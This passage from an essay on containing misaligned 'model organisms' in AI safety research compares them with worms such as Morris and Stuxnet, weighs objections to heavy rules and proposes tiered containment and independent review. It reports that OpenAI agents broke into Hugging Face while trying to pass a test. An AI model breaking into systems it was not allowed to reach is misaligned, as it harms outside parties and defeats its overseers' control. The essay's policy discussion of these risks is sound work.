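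The objection is right that elaborate measures to keep a stored file from escaping are a waste of money, because the file cannot act by itself. But EternalBlue could not act by itself either, so the comparison with stolen tools still holds, though only for misaligned models that somebody would want to steal or that people might use by mistake.

A related objection is that malware authors design worms to spread, while researchers train model organisms to show some other behaviour. Morris and the makers of Stuxnet and NotPetya all wrote code to get into more machines. Training a model to flatter people teaches it nothing about breaking into computers. Hubinger and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

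Hurst disagrees, arguing that the Morris worm, Stuxnet and modern agents all caused trouble because their makers gave them goals without adequate limits. Stuxnet is a poor example because its makers most likely chose methods that would spread it widely, whereas Hurst blames a design flaw. His argument is stronger for agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they were trying to pass a test, though nobody had designed them to leave it. The objection therefore applies to chatbots but not to capable agents with tools, whatever their makers trained them to do.

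The most practical objection is that heavy rules would slow research that protects people. On AXRP, Hubinger explained that his team builds model organisms to check whether Anthropic's safeguards work against the failures they are supposed to prevent. If rules delayed that work, the company might have to rely on untested safeguards. Something similar happened after Cohen's virus experiments, when administrators banned even the additions that could have helped track viruses.

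The rules should depend on the model. A small public model with a harmless behaviour needs only a label and a list of copies, which might take an afternoon. Encryption and vetting make sense for models with harmful behaviours that are hard to detect. Only capable agents, and misaligned models built on the most advanced private models, would justify an isolated facility.

Researchers would have to decide which rules apply to their own models, and people who choose this work may be less worried about it than others. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* recommends independent review of containment plans and suggests learning from how biologists review research that could be misused. But reviewers can be too cautious, since they have little to lose by refusing. A laboratory could limit that problem by reserving review for agents that can attack other computers, because a mistake with those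 would be hardest to undo.
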